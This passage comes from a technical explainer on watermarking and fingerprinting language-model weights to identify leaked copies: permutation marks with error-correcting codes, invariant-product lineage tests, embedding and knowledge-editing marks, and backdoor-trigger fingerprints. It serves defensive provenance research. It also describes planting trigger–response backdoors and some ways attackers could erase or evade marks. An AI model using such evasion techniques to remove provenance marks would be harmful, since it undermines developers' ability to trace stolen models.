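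Alice also needs a way to turn numbers into derangements. Published algorithms assign a number to each derangement of a list and convert between the two in time proportional to the list's length, so she never has to write out all the derangements. If she needs q different symbols and there are D derangements, she spreads the symbols evenly over the numbering by representing symbol i with derangement number α·i, where α = ⌊D/q⌋.

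Four items, for example, have nine derangements. In dictionary order, numbered from 0 to 8, they are

2143, 2341, 2413, 3142, 3412, 3421, 4123, 4312, 4321.

For four symbols, α is 2, so Alice uses the derangements numbered 0, 2, 4 and 6, which are 2143, 2413, 3412 and 4123. Suppose she stored 2413 and somebody swapped the last two items. She now reads 2431, which is not a derangement because item 3 is in third place, so she knows that somebody has interfered. She would also detect a change to 2341, because although it is a derangement, its number is 1, which is not a multiple of 2.

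Only four of the 24 possible orders are valid here, so a random shuffle would pass as genuine one time in six. Longer lists make this far less likely. Luan and colleagues prove that if someone applies a uniformly random permutation to a slot with d items, the result decodes to some symbol with probability at most q/d!, because all d! orders are equally likely and at most q of them are valid.

Models with grouped-query attention need a more elaborate numbering for their heads, because one symbol has to determine both the order of the groups and the order of the query heads within each group. Alice again multiplies the symbol by a step size, then divides the product by two different primes and keeps the remainders. The first remainder determines the order of the groups. She writes the second so that each digit determines the order within one group. If each group has four query heads, she uses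 base 9, because four heads have nine derangements. When she reads the copy, she uses the Chinese remainder theorem to reconstruct the product from the two remainders.

### Making up for damaged slots

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the reader can recover it after part of it has been lost. Luan and colleagues use generalized Reed–Solomon codes, a relative of the codes that protect data on compact discs. The code turns a message of k symbols into a codeword of n symbols, one for each slot. (Here k counts symbols in the message, whereas for Fernandez and colleagues it counted bits per slot.)

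The encoder treats the k symbols as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates it at n different points, and multiplies each value by a constant chosen for that position. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a set of q symbols that is closed under addition, subtraction, multiplication and division by anything except zero. Two different polynomials with k coefficients agree at no more than k − 1 points, so any k correct values determine the message.

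The code distinguishes between two kinds of damage. An erasure is a symbol that Alice knows to be wrong, and an error is one that looks valid but isn't. If S is the number of erasures and E the number of errors, she can always recover the message as long as

2E + S ≤ n − k.

The rule comes from counting how many symbols each codeword matches. Without the erasures, n − S symbols remain. The true codeword matches all of these except the E errors, which gives n − S − E matches. A false codeword can match at most k − 1 of the correct symbols and, in the worst case, all E errors. The true codeword has more matches than any false one whenever n − S − E is greater than k − 1 + E, which rearranges to the rule above. An error counts double because it removes a match from the true codeword and can add one to a false codeword.

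Recognizing damage is worth so much effort because a damaged slot uses up two units of the code's capacity if Alice misses it, but only one if she recognizes it.

### The numbers for Llama 3.2 1B

Luan and colleagues require at least ten million identifiers and want at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing a damaged slot. A small k leaves more room for correction, and a small q makes damaged slots easier to recognize, but the number of identifiers is q^k, so k and q cannot both be small.

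They start with k = 1, which puts the whole identifier in one symbol. The field then needs ten million symbols, and the next power of two is 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. Whether that is too many depends on the slot with the fewest possible orders, which is the one for the attention heads. Llama 3.2 1B has eight groups of four query heads. There are 14,833 derangements of eight groups and nine derangements of each group of four, so the number of permissible orders is

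14,833 × 9⁸ ≈ 6.4 × 10¹¹.

Dividing this by 2²⁴ gives about 38,000. Even if an attacker's shuffles always produced permissible derangements, each equally likely, they would pass as genuine only about once in 38,000 tries. This meets the target, so k = 1 and q = 2²⁴.

With n = 33 slots, n − k is 32, so Alice can recover the identifier from a copy with up to 32 damaged slots if she knows which ones are damaged. If she can't identify any of them, she can correct only 16.

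For k = 1, the Reed–Solomon polynomial has only one coefficient, so it is a constant. The codeword is therefore the identifier repeated 33 times, each time multiplied by a different constant that Alice keeps secret. This is why a single intact slot is enough, but if someone overwrites all 33 slots, there is nothing left to correct.

In practice, Alice will miss damage far less often than the target allows. An attacker who doesn't restrict the shuffle to derangements can arrange the heads of one layer in about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ orders, of which 2²⁴ are valid, so a uniformly random choice passes about once in 265 million tries. For a neuron slot there are 8,192! orders, a number with more than 28,000 digits, and the chance of passing is effectively zero.

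Attackers need not choose a shuffle uniformly at random, so Luan and colleagues simulated 100 million tampered head slots for each of several strategies. Swapping two heads or shuffling the heads within one group never escaped detection. Moving all the items in a single random cycle, or applying a random derangement, escaped detection more often than a uniform shuffle, and sometimes more often than theory predicts for a uniform shuffle. Every estimated escape rate was below 1 in 10,000. They did not search for the best possible strategy, which would depend on a numbering that the attacker doesn't know.

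Llama 3.2 3B has fewer heads to reorder. Its eight groups have three query heads each, and three items have only two derangements. That leaves 14,833 × 2⁸, or about 3.8 million, permissible orders, fewer than the required number of identifiers. The field has to shrink to 256 symbols to keep damage recognizable, so the identifier takes up three symbols. Any three intact slots out of 57 determine it, so the code still tolerates 54 damaged slots.

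A slot in this scheme is damaged when its order decodes to no symbol. Alice can usually still read the order and undo it. This is important for the coordinates that all layers share, since their order affects the rows or columns of every other matrix. She reads the shared order first, from the embedding matrix, whose rows stay in place because each belongs to a particular token. Once she has undone it, the remaining matrices line up with the originals, and she can read the other slots in parallel.

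### Reading an order without a list of candidates

Alice can't try all 16.8 million valid orders for each slot. Luan and colleagues instead compute the distance between every leaked column and every original column, then find the one-to-one matching with the smallest total distance. This is called a linear assignment problem. There are d! ways to match d columns, but known algorithms find the best one in a number of steps that grows no faster than d³.

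In the three-neuron example, the distances are as follows.

| Leaked column | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.2 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Third | 2.9 | 0.2 | 4.3 |

Alice chooses one entry from each row and each column to make the total as small as possible, which gives C, A, B. This is the same order as before, and she found it without knowing which four orders were in use.

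Luan and colleagues prove that the best matching is the true order if the two closest original columns are more than twice as far apart as any column has moved. In the example, each column has moved by 0.22 and the two closest, A and C, are 2.24 apart, so the condition holds easily. Suppose a column has moved by ε and is matched with a wrong original that is δ away from the right one. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the matched columns is at least δ − ε, whereas the right match would have a distance of ε. The mistake therefore adds at least δ − 2ε to the total distance, which is positive under the condition.

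Under this condition, every leaked column would be closer to its own original than to any other, so Alice wouldn't need to solve an assignment problem. Matching all the columns jointly helps in harder cases that the theorem doesn't cover, such as when a few columns have moved so far that their nearest original is the wrong one. The correct matches of the other columns can then rule out the mistake.

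The same theorem holds for attention heads. Alice moves whole blocks of columns in this case, so the distance used to match two heads is the sum of the distances between their corresponding columns.

Other function-preserving rewritings can interfere with this comparison, and Luan and colleagues deal with two of them. The first scales the normalization gains, which also rescales the rows of the next matrix. Alice cancels this by dividing every row, in both the original and the leaked matrix, by its own length. Reordering the columns doesn't change a row's length. For example, the row (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If Alice swaps the columns and somebody then doubles the row, she finds (8, 6), which has length 10 and becomes (0.8, 0.6), so the scaling is gone but the swap is still visible.

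This works for positive factors, as the proof assumes. A negative factor also preserves the model's function, but it would flip the sign of the normalized row. Alice could probably solve this by comparing absolute values. In a SwiGLU block, someone can also rescale individual columns of W_up, and dividing the rows does not undo that. The columns of W_gate can't be rescaled without changing the outputs, so Alice can read the order of the neurons from W_gate.

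The second rewriting inserts an invertible matrix between the queries and the keys. It changes W_Q and W_K but not W_V, so Alice reads the order of the heads from W_V. Under grouped-query attention, she can get only the order of the groups this way. She has to get the order of the query heads within each group from W_O, which the rewriting also does not change.

Alice can reliably match heads by their value weights only if nobody rewrites those weights. Inserting the invertible matrix C described earlier between a head's values and its block of W_O mixes the head's columns of W_V until they no longer resemble the originals. Luan and colleagues don't list this rewriting among those they defend against. Alice could instead match heads by the product W_VW_O, because C cancels out of it, though reading would take longer.

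### How long reading takes

Luan and colleagues timed their method against the 2023 search through candidate permutations, on a machine with 25 processor cores and a GPU. The times below, in seconds, are for reading a mark.

| Model | Matching columns | Searching a list of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.7 | 423.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 129.2 | 828.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 228.0 | 705.3 |

Matching was about 13 times faster on Llama 2 7B and three times faster on Gemma, where the program had to process the slots one at a time because it lacked memory. Matching took 6.7 seconds on Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model tested. Insertion is quick with either method. On Llama 2 7B, it took 4.0 seconds with the new method and 4.6 seconds with the old one.

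The 423.1-second figure is evidently for full matrices, since the shortcut with 100 rows took only 9.2 seconds on two cores. Matching columns is therefore much faster than an accurate search but no faster than a rough one. Marks made of scalings or query-key rotations were also faster to read, taking 15.5 and 4.7 seconds on the same machine.

Luan and colleagues attribute the improvement to their algorithm's lower complexity, which is true when the list of candidates is long. But the 2023 experiments used only 256 candidate orders, and measuring the distance between every pair among 11,008 neurons takes about as much arithmetic as trying 11,008 orders. With so few candidates, the faster times probably come more from the implementation, because a computer can calculate all the distances through large matrix multiplications, which run very efficiently, and can process many slots at once.

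A better argument for matching is that its running time doesn't depend on how many orders Alice might have used. This makes a field of 2²⁴ symbols practical, which in turn makes it possible to recognize a slot that somebody has shuffled. Because matching takes little computation, a developer can also replace identifiers regularly. Luan and colleagues suggest issuing temporary identifiers and changing the code's parameters at each renewal, so that anyone who has begun to work out the scheme has to start again.

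### Reading without the original

Both schemes compare the leaked copy with the original weights, but the order of rows and columns can also carry a message that anyone with the right program can read without those weights. Wood and Stringer define a standard order in advance. To find it, their program sorts the entries within each row, then ranks the rows by the first entry in which they differ. The message is a number identifying the permutation that turns this standard order into the actual one. Because sorting removes the effect of column order on each row, the program can read a matrix's row order and column order separately.

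They used this method to fill Mistral 7B's entire capacity with an animated image and a little padding, and recovered the image perfectly from the saved file.

Wood and Stringer assume that the recipient runs the model exactly as it arrived, without fine-tuning or quantizing it, but Alice can't assume that. If a small change to the weights swaps two neighboring rows in the standard order, the permutation's number changes, and the decoded message may be completely different. Alice can avoid this problem by comparing each row with its original, because a row would have to change a great deal before she mistook it for another. This non-blind check is less convenient because it requires the original weights, but it allows an equivalent-copy watermark to tolerate ordinary modification.

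### Training once for all recipients

Making equivalent copies takes much less computation than fine-tuning the model separately for each recipient. The advantage is smaller over a method that trains only once. In *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) write the identifier as a string of symbols and train a small weight update for every possible symbol at every position. To mark a copy, the developer picks the updates that spell out the recipient's identifier and adds them to the attention weights. When a prompt contains a secret trigger, the updates steer the router toward particular experts, and the choice of experts reveals one symbol.

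On a single GPU, training the full set of updates took 1.3 hours for the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE and 2.1 hours for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, another model of that type. Making each marked copy then took 0.6 seconds for OLMoE and 3.2 seconds for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on a desktop processor, which is in the same range as reordering weights. The developer has to repeat the training for each new base model, but a few hours on one GPU is negligible compared with the compute needed to create the model.

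The choice between the two approaches therefore no longer depends on resources alone, at least for mixture-of-experts models. Equivalent copies preserve the model's function and need no training data, triggers or tests of whether updates interfere with one another. The trained updates change what the model computes, but they also let Liu and colleagues trace a copy from its next-token probabilities, without access to its weights.

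## Marking quantities that equivalent copies share

A recipient can erase an equivalent-copy watermark by rearranging the weights again, so an invariant-quantity watermark uses numbers that such rearranging doesn't change. But all equivalent copies share these numbers, so Alice can't use them to tell recipients apart unless she gives out copies that are not quite equivalent.

### A product that cancels the rewritings

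The product W_QW_Kᵀ survives an invertible matrix P between queries and keys, but not a reordering of the shared coordinates. Token embeddings can absorb that reordering. Let X be a matrix with the embeddings of some chosen tokens as its rows, and define

M = XW_QW_KᵀXᵀ.

Each entry of M is a score between one token's query and another's key in the first layer, leaving out normalization and position. Suppose somebody reorders the shared coordinates with a permutation matrix S and also inserts P. The weights become

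X′ = XS, W_Q′ = SᵀW_QP, W_K′ = SᵀW_K(Pᵀ)⁻¹,

and the new product is

M′ = XS · SᵀW_QP · P⁻¹W_KᵀS · SᵀXᵀ = XW_QW_KᵀXᵀ = M.

Each S is multiplied by an Sᵀ and P by its inverse, so they cancel. The rows of X stay in the same order because each belongs to a particular token, so Alice knows which ones to use.

For example, take two tokens with embeddings (1, 2) and (3, 1), and a head with a single query coordinate and a single key coordinate. If W_Q is the column (1, 1) and W_K is the column (2, 1), the queries are 3 and 4 and the keys are 4 and 7, so

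M = [12, 21; 16, 28].

Now someone swaps the two shared coordinates, doubles the query weights and halves the key weights. The embeddings become (2, 1) and (1, 3), W_Q becomes (2, 2) and W_K becomes (0.5, 1). The queries are now 6 and 8 and the keys are 2 and 3.5, which give the same M. The product W_QW_Kᵀ, which leaves out the embeddings, changes from [2, 1; 2, 1] to [1, 2; 1, 2].

In a layer with several heads, the full product is the sum of the heads' products, so the order of the heads doesn't matter either. A rotation of the residual stream cancels just as a reordering does, because an orthogonal matrix times its transpose is also the identity.

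If somebody multiplies the normalization gains g by α and divides the rows of W_Q and W_K by α, each matrix contributes a factor of 1/α to M. Alice can remove both factors by using X diag(g) in place of X. If α is the same for every coordinate, she can also ignore them, because they only multiply M by the constant 1/α².

Alice can therefore compare two such products without restoring the original order of the coordinates, but she has to restore it if her check uses W_QW_Kᵀ alone or the individual entries of an embedding.

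### Recognizing models that carry no mark

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, used products of this kind to test whether one model was derived from another. They had noticed that further training barely changes the direction of a finished model's weights. They joined all of each model's weights into one long vector and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. LLaMA-7B's similarity was at least 0.995 with ten models that others had trained from it, and at most about 0.015 with four models trained independently.

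This direction depends on the model's random initialization. Zeng and colleagues trained four 350-million-parameter models on the same data in the same order, but with different random seeds, and got completely different directions. Two models therefore do not look related just because they share an architecture and a dataset.

They also tried to reduce this similarity by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the data for Alpaca, one of its descendants, with an added penalty for resembling the original weights. By the time the similarity had fallen to 0.97, the model's average score on eight benchmarks was 40.3, compared with 62.5 for ordinary Alpaca. The failure of this one training method doesn't show that the direction is hard to change. Reordering the neurons changes it without reducing performance, so a lineage test needs invariant quantities.

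The test uses three of them per layer:

M_a = XW_QW_KᵀXᵀ, M_b = XW_VW_OXᵀ, M_f = XW_1W_2Xᵀ.

An invertible matrix inserted between the value and output matrices cancels in M_b, and a reordering of the feed-forward neurons cancels in M_f. Zeng and colleagues compute all three quantities for the last two layers. They multiply token embeddings directly by late-layer weights, which the model never does, since its late layers receive vectors that earlier layers have altered. The test still works because all layers share the same order of coordinates.

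The method sorts the vocabulary by how often each token appears in a standard set of texts, discards tokens that never appear, and chooses the 4,096 rarest of the rest. It uses rare tokens because further training changes them least. Discarding unused tokens also removes most tokens added to the vocabulary for a new language.

Zeng and colleagues' list of rewritings is incomplete, although they state that it covers every one that keeps the architecture and the outputs the same. Their derivation leaves out normalization, so it misses the scaling of individual gains. The list also omits rotations of the residual stream, although these don't change the three products once the gains are included.

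In tests on existing models, Zeng and colleagues used the products to match all 51 descendants in their collection to the right one of 18 base models. Among 28 independently trained models, the average similarity was 0.004, though one pair, GPT-2 Large and Cerebras-GPT 1.3B, reached 0.18. In later tests, the method identified the right base model in all 48 cases in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, a 2026 comparison, and perfectly separated descendants from unrelated models for all six base models in *SEAL*.

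The products are less stable under training than the raw weights, probably because each product multiplies four matrices and so combines the changes in all of them. Chinese-Alpaca, a model trained extensively on Chinese text, has a similarity to LLaMA-7B of 0.995 on the weights and 0.914 on the products. The lowest similarity for any descendant was 0.826, for the bilingual model BiLLa. These values are still far above those of unrelated models, but this is an empirical result, because the algebra above covers only rewritings, not training.

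A company may want to offer this test without publishing its weights. Zeng and colleagues point out that publishing only the products can still reveal the model's width, through their rank. They therefore convert the products into a picture of a dog, designed so that related models get similar dogs, and add a cryptographic proof that the company computed the picture honestly. In a study with 72 people, 94.7 percent of answers about which models were related were correct.

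None of this helps Alice find a leaker, since all the copies she hands out have the same products.

### Writing a mark into the embeddings

The method that Guo and colleagues at Lenovo proposed in July 2025 does distinguish between recipients. It keeps the query-key product unchanged and changes the embeddings of some other tokens so that they satisfy equations involving that product. The equations can differ between recipients, and they still hold after someone rewrites the query and key matrices.

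Alice first chooses t tokens, typically ten, and computes an invariant matrix A with one row of d numbers for each. The tokens should be common ones, so that nobody can delete them from the vocabulary without harming the model. The published algorithm has a gap here, because it computes only one query-key score per token but then treats that number as a row of length d. The later steps make sense if each row instead lists a token's scores against d other tokens. Such a row would stay the same under every rewriting that preserves M.

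She then chooses 50 tokens at random to carry the mark, excluding those used to compute A, because changing their embeddings would change A. Rare tokens would be the least noticeable choice, but an attacker could delete them more easily.

For each token that will carry the mark, Alice draws a secret permutation and uses it to reorder the token's embedding. She keeps the first d − t entries, which form a column u, and solves for new values of the last t entries, v, so that A times the whole column is zero. If A₁ contains the first d − t columns of A and A₂ contains the last t, the condition is

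A₁u + A₂v = 0, so v = −A₂⁻¹A₁u.

There are t equations and t unknowns, so the solution is unique as long as A₂ has an inverse. If A₂ is close to having no inverse, the solution can contain very large values. Alice guards against this by shuffling the entries within each row of A until the condition number of A₂, which measures how strongly A₂ can magnify errors, falls below a limit. She records these shuffles too.

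The solved values may still be much larger than ordinary weights, so she divides them by a fixed factor, for example 1,000, before storing them. She then undoes the secret permutation and writes the row back into the embedding matrix. The permutations are her key, because without them an outsider doesn't know which entries of a row she changed or how to line them up with A.

Here is the procedure with d = 3, t = 1 and no scaling factor. Let A be the single row (2, 1, 4), and let the token's embedding be (5, 3, 2). The secret permutation moves the first entry to the end, giving (3, 2, 5). Alice keeps the 3 and the 2 and solves

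2·3 + 1·2 + 4v = 0,

which gives v = −2. She undoes the permutation and stores (−2, 3, 2).

### Detecting the mark by rank

When Alice finds a suspect model, she first restores the order of its shared coordinates. The mark depends on the positions of individual entries within an embedding, so a reordering by S would scramble it even though A is unaffected. She matches each column of the suspect embedding matrix to the most similar column of her original. Each column of Llama 3's embedding matrix has 128,256 entries, so mistakes are unlikely. The check is non-blind because this step requires the original.

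She then recomputes A from the suspect's weights, applies the secret permutation to each marked row, multiplies the last t entries by the scaling factor and checks whether the product with A is close to zero.

After fine-tuning or quantization, the result won't be exactly zero, and there is no obvious standard for how close to zero it must be. Guo and colleagues solve this by also trying many random permutations of the same row and ranking the results by size. Suppose later training has changed the stored row in the example to (−2.1, 3.1, 2.1). Its six permutations give the following results.

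| Order of the row's entries | Product with A | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2.1, −2.1 (secret key) | −0.1 | 1 |
| 2.1, 3.1, −2.1 | −1.1 | 2 |
| −2.1, 3.1, 2.1 | 7.3 | 3 |
| −2.1, 2.1, 3.1 | 10.3 | 4 |
| 3.1, −2.1, 2.1 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 2.1, −2.1, 3.1 | 14.5 | 6 |

Ranking also takes care of any single factor by which someone has multiplied the whole of A, because all the results change in proportion.

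One low rank is weak evidence, so Alice counts how many of the 50 rows have one. If she accepts ranks in the lowest 20 percent, a wrong key passes each row with a probability of 0.2, or about ten rows on average. If she requires at least 30 rows to pass, the probability of a false match is about 7 in 10 billion for one wrong key and 0.007 percent for any of 100,000 wrong keys. These figures assume that the rows pass or fail independently. Because the rows all use the same A, that assumption needs testing on unmarked models, and Guo and colleagues don't report such a test.

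Two details of the published algorithm weaken the link between the mark and the invariant. The detector adds up the t results for a row before ranking them, so it checks a single combined equation instead of t separate ones. The scaling factor is a bigger concern. A random permutation usually puts ordinary weights in the last t places, where the detector multiplies them by 1,000. If the stored values are much smaller than ordinary weights, the right key will rank low because it selects unusually small numbers, even if A has changed. Guo and colleagues say they adjust the factor so that the stored values resemble ordinary weights, which should prevent this. Running the detector with a deliberately wrong A would show whether it does.

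### One recipient or many

The steps so far are for what Guo and colleagues call single-user mode, in which the mark shows only that a model is Alice's. In multi-user mode, each recipient gets a different set of marked tokens and different permutations. Alice has to try every recipient's key on the leaked model and see which ones pass, because the mark doesn't encode an identifier as an equivalent copy's mark does.

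Recipients who compare their copies could find the marked tokens, because those tokens' embedding rows are the ones that differ. Multi-user mode therefore adds noise to the embeddings of all the other tokens. Alice rotates the embedding matrix with a secret orthogonal matrix B, sets a few randomly chosen entries in each row to plus or minus the typical size of a weight, and rotates back. This roughly preserves each row's length. She also computes the mark in the rotated coordinates, so that rotating back spreads each changed entry over the whole row.

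The noise has to differ from copy to copy, because identical noise would cancel out if two recipients subtracted one embedding matrix from the other. When up to eight recipients averaged their weights in simulations, the mark became harder to detect as the group grew.

### How much the mark changes the model

This method only approximately preserves the model's function. In single-user mode, with ten solved values in each of 50 rows, it changes 500 of the roughly 525 million numbers in Llama 3 8B's embedding matrix. If an input contains none of the 50 tokens, the outputs don't change, because Llama 3 8B doesn't reuse its embeddings to score the next token. Gemma 2B does reuse them, so the scores of the 50 tokens change for every input. In multi-user mode, nearly every row changes, so the model's outputs change slightly for any text.

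Guo and colleagues compared scores on ten benchmarks. For Llama 3 8B, the average was 65.56 without a mark, 65.58 with a single-user mark and 65.59 with a multi-user mark. Both marks used ten solved values per row. No single-user score moved by more than 0.32 points. Multi-user scores moved by up to 3.6 points, some up and some down, which fits the larger change to the weights.

The results for the other two models are harder to interpret. Marking Phi-3 apparently raised its score on one task from 60.7 to 65.2 and lowered it on another from 83.1 to 77.4, while the four single-user versions differed by no more than 0.1 points on any task. Changing a few hundred numbers is unlikely to shift scores that much, so the unmarked model was probably tested under different settings. With Gemma 2B, one multi-user version scored 28.9 on a task where the unmarked model scored 1.0. A score as low as 1.0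 usually means that the test program couldn't find answers in the model's output, so a small change in style can shift it a lot. Distortion would be a better measure than any of these benchmarks, but Guo and colleagues don't report it.

Their experiments found the mark in every unmodified copy of all three models, and most marked rows kept a low rank after fine-tuning.

### Marks attached to known facts

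*SEAL*, from November 2025, attaches its watermark to a model's knowledge. The reasoning is that anyone who fine-tunes a stolen model wants to keep that knowledge, so the watermark should last. The watermark also carries a message, usually of 64 bits.

For each bit, Alice picks a fact the model is already confident of, such as that Paris is the capital of France. She draws two random perpendicular vectors for each fact, one for 0 and one for 1. She then takes the hidden representation of the subject "Paris", which is the residual stream vector at a chosen layer, and searches for a small offset that turns it toward the vector for the desired bit and away from all the others. The search also penalizes any loss of confidence in the answer "France".

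The next step is to change the weights so that the model produces these offsets by itself. The method uses a technique called model editing, which treats the second matrix of a feed-forward block as a store of facts. Let k_i be the vector that enters this matrix for fact i, written as a column, and let δ_i be the desired offset. The change to the matrix is

Δ = (Σδ_ik_iᵀ)(C + Σk_ik_iᵀ)⁻¹,

where C summarizes the inputs that the matrix receives from ordinary text. The formula balances getting the offsets right against leaving the block's other outputs alone.

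If Alice has the suspect model's weights, she runs the model on each fact and checks which of the two vectors is closer to the hidden representation. Otherwise, she uses each vector's slight effect on the scores of possible next tokens. Before releasing her model, she records which tokens react most to each vector and how strongly. She then asks the suspect model about the same facts and compares its scores for those tokens with her records. This only works if the interface returns scores for tokens she chooses, which not every company allows.

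Fine-tuning shifts these scores, so Alice also compares the suspect's answers about a separate set of facts with the marked model's earlier answers, and corrects her records for the difference. Across five fine-tuned models, this correction reduced the share of wrong bits from between 4.7 and 15.6 percent to at most 1.6 percent, or one bit in 64. The published correction formula doesn't follow from the assumptions behind it. If w is the recorded pattern, μ the average shift, Σ its covariance, and λ and ρ the two constants in the statistical model, those assumptions give

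w + (I + λρΣ)⁻¹μ,

which is a different expression. The case for the correction therefore rests on the measured improvement.

*SEAL* reports tests of fine-tuning, quantization to 8 bits, distillation and model merging on six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. With access to the weights, the average share of wrong bits stayed below 1 percent in every test. Without access, the worst result was 4.1 percent, for merging. The distillation and merging tests were milder than a reader might expect. In the distillation test, the marked model was the student, so it started with the mark in its weights, whereas distillation usually means training a new model to imitate a stolen one. The merging test combined 70 percent of the marked model with 30 percent of what was apparently its own fine-tuned version, which would carry the mark too.

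For legal disputes, the paper recommends accepting only a perfect match, because the chance of matching 64 random bits is 1 in 2⁶⁴. Under that rule, Alice would have failed to prove ownership of three of the five fine-tuned models, which each had one wrong bit. Allowing a single error would raise the chance of a false match only to 65 in 2⁶⁴, which is still negligible.

The mark also affects performance. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, scores differed from those of the unmarked models by 0.022 with 64 bits and 0.058 with 512. These appear to be fractions of 1, so the second is nearly six percentage points, although the paper calls the effect negligible.

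### Marks in a stable subspace

In *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) search for directions in the hidden representation that are important to how the model works and hard to disturb, instead of choosing facts. They take the vector r for the last token of a text at one intermediate layer and compute two matrices from many texts.

The matrix F measures importance. It averages ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the model's prediction error with respect to r. For a direction u, the number uᵀFu is large if moving r along u has a strong effect on the predictions. The matrix C measures disturbance. Ding and colleagues simulate compression by projecting r onto fewer dimensions, adding random noise or setting some of its entries to zero, and then average the squared changes in each direction. They look for directions that satisfy

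Fu = λCu.

This is a generalized eigenvalue problem. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ shows that λ = uᵀFu / uᵀCu, which is importance per unit of disturbance. A direction with importance 6 and disturbance 2 has λ = 3, while one with importance 2 and disturbance 0.1 has λ = 20.

Ding and colleagues mark directions with intermediate scores, because marking those with the highest scores damages the model and marks in low-scoring directions are easy to erase. They fine-tune the model so that, on a secret set of prompts, its hidden representation has positive or negative components along secret vectors within the chosen subspace. The sign of a component encodes a bit. Another term in the training objective keeps the representation of ordinary text close to the original. To read a bit, Alice needs the suspect model's weights. She averages the corresponding component over all the secret prompts and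 takes the sign of the average.

The eigenvalue problem has an exact solution, but it is optimal only for the simulated disturbances, so experiments are needed to test whether the same directions withstand real modifications. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 12.5 percent, which is consistent with an 8-bit message. They correspond to the following numbers of correct bits.

| Model | Distillation | LoRA fine-tuning | Noise | Pruning | Quantization |
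|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Random guessing would get at least five of eight bits right 36 percent of the time, so the result for Llama 3 after distillation is not evidence of a mark on its own. Its overall detection score was better preserved, at 79 percent of the original value. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. All of DeepSeek's bits survived it, but the model's detection score fell from 3.75 to 0.66, below an unmarked Qwen model's score of 1.37. Alice would therefore need a separate threshold for each model.

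Watermarking also degraded DeepSeek's performance the most. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 59.5 to 77.3, and its scores on two benchmarks fell by six to seven points. Perplexity rose by 0.4 to 0.9 for the other four models.

Neither of these trained marks is invariant in the algebraic sense. Reordering or rotating the residual stream turns a hidden representation r into rS or rU, but Alice's secret vectors stay the same, so her white-box check would fail until she used her original weights to undo the change. The guarantees from Ding and colleagues don't cover attackers who rearrange the internal representation, and the tests in *SEAL* don't include any function-preserving rewriting. Such rewriting doesn't affect the black-box check in *SEAL*, because that check uses only the model's outputs.

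## Marking a model with secret triggers

A company that sells access to a stolen model keeps the weights on its own servers, so outsiders can only send prompts and read the answers. Alice can't read an equivalent-copy watermark or most marks tied to invariant quantities from those answers. A court might order the company to hand over the weights, but she would first need some evidence that the model is hers.

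A backdoor watermark can provide that evidence with a few queries, and she can test as many services as she likes. The check requires only that her text reach the model unchanged and that she see the model's output. Some methods that their inventors call black-box need more access.

### Making and checking a backdoor

Alice chooses pairs of a trigger x and a response y, then fine-tunes the model to make −log p(y|x) small for every pair, where p(y|x) is the probability that the model continues x with y. Training on a handful of strange examples can damage a model, so she mixes in ordinary examples or holds the weights close to their old values. To check a suspect model, she sends it the triggers, counts the expected responses and compares the count with a threshold.

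*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) applied this method to large generative models. Earlier versions for smaller language models used short triggers such as "cf", which generative models had trouble associating with a response. The paper's ten triggers are longer, each a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random vocabulary tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". All ten have the same response, the Japanese word for hedgehog. The training set has only 60 examples, made up of the ten triggers and five ordinary instructions for each, and marking the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 took under a minute on one GPU. The paper reports that all 11 models in its main tests gave the right response before release and that the mark did not affect their normal behavior.

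That result depends on how the developer trains the mark. Updating all the weights on so few nonsensical examples lowered benchmark scores. To limit this damage, the paper offers a version that trains only the token embeddings and a small added module, which the developer keeps. Checking a suspect model then requires access to its weights, because the developer must combine its embeddings with this module and the rest of the original weights. For black-box checks, the paper recommends updating all the weights and writing the triggers as dialogues.

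The paper also argues that comparing weights can't establish where a model came from. It measures a distance of 189 between LLaMA 2 7B and its descendant Llemma, a mathematics model, but only 145 between LLaMA 2 7B and Amber, an unrelated model. This is a good argument against using raw distance, but not against lineage tests based on invariant quantities, such as the one by Zeng and colleagues.

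### Responses the model might have given anyway

Random characters make poor triggers because a company can refuse prompts that look like gibberish. Natural sentences are harder to filter, but training a model to answer them with random words damages it more. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, attribute this to how unlikely the random responses are. Training has to change the model a lot to turn a word with almost no probability into the most likely one.

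Perinucleus sampling picks responses that are unusual but sensible. For each trigger, a language model writes a sentence that starts with one of the 10,000 most common English words, and 16 tokens of that text serve as the trigger. The model to be marked then ranks all possible next tokens by probability. The nucleus is the shortest run of tokens from the top of the ranking whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold t. The response is chosen at random from the k tokens just below the nucleus.

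Suppose the six most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.12, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03. With t = 0.8, the nucleus is the top three, whose probabilities add up to 0.82. With k = 3, the response is one of the next three tokens. In a published example, the trigger ends with the statement that proteins "play a vital role", and the response begins "as enzymes". If the response has several tokens, this procedure chooses only the first, and the rest are the model's most likely continuation.

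With t = 0.8, no response can have a probability above 0.2, and the average was 0.014. Benchmark scores stayed roughly level until t passed 0.9, then fell sharply. They also fell when k was large, because the choice then becomes nearly random.

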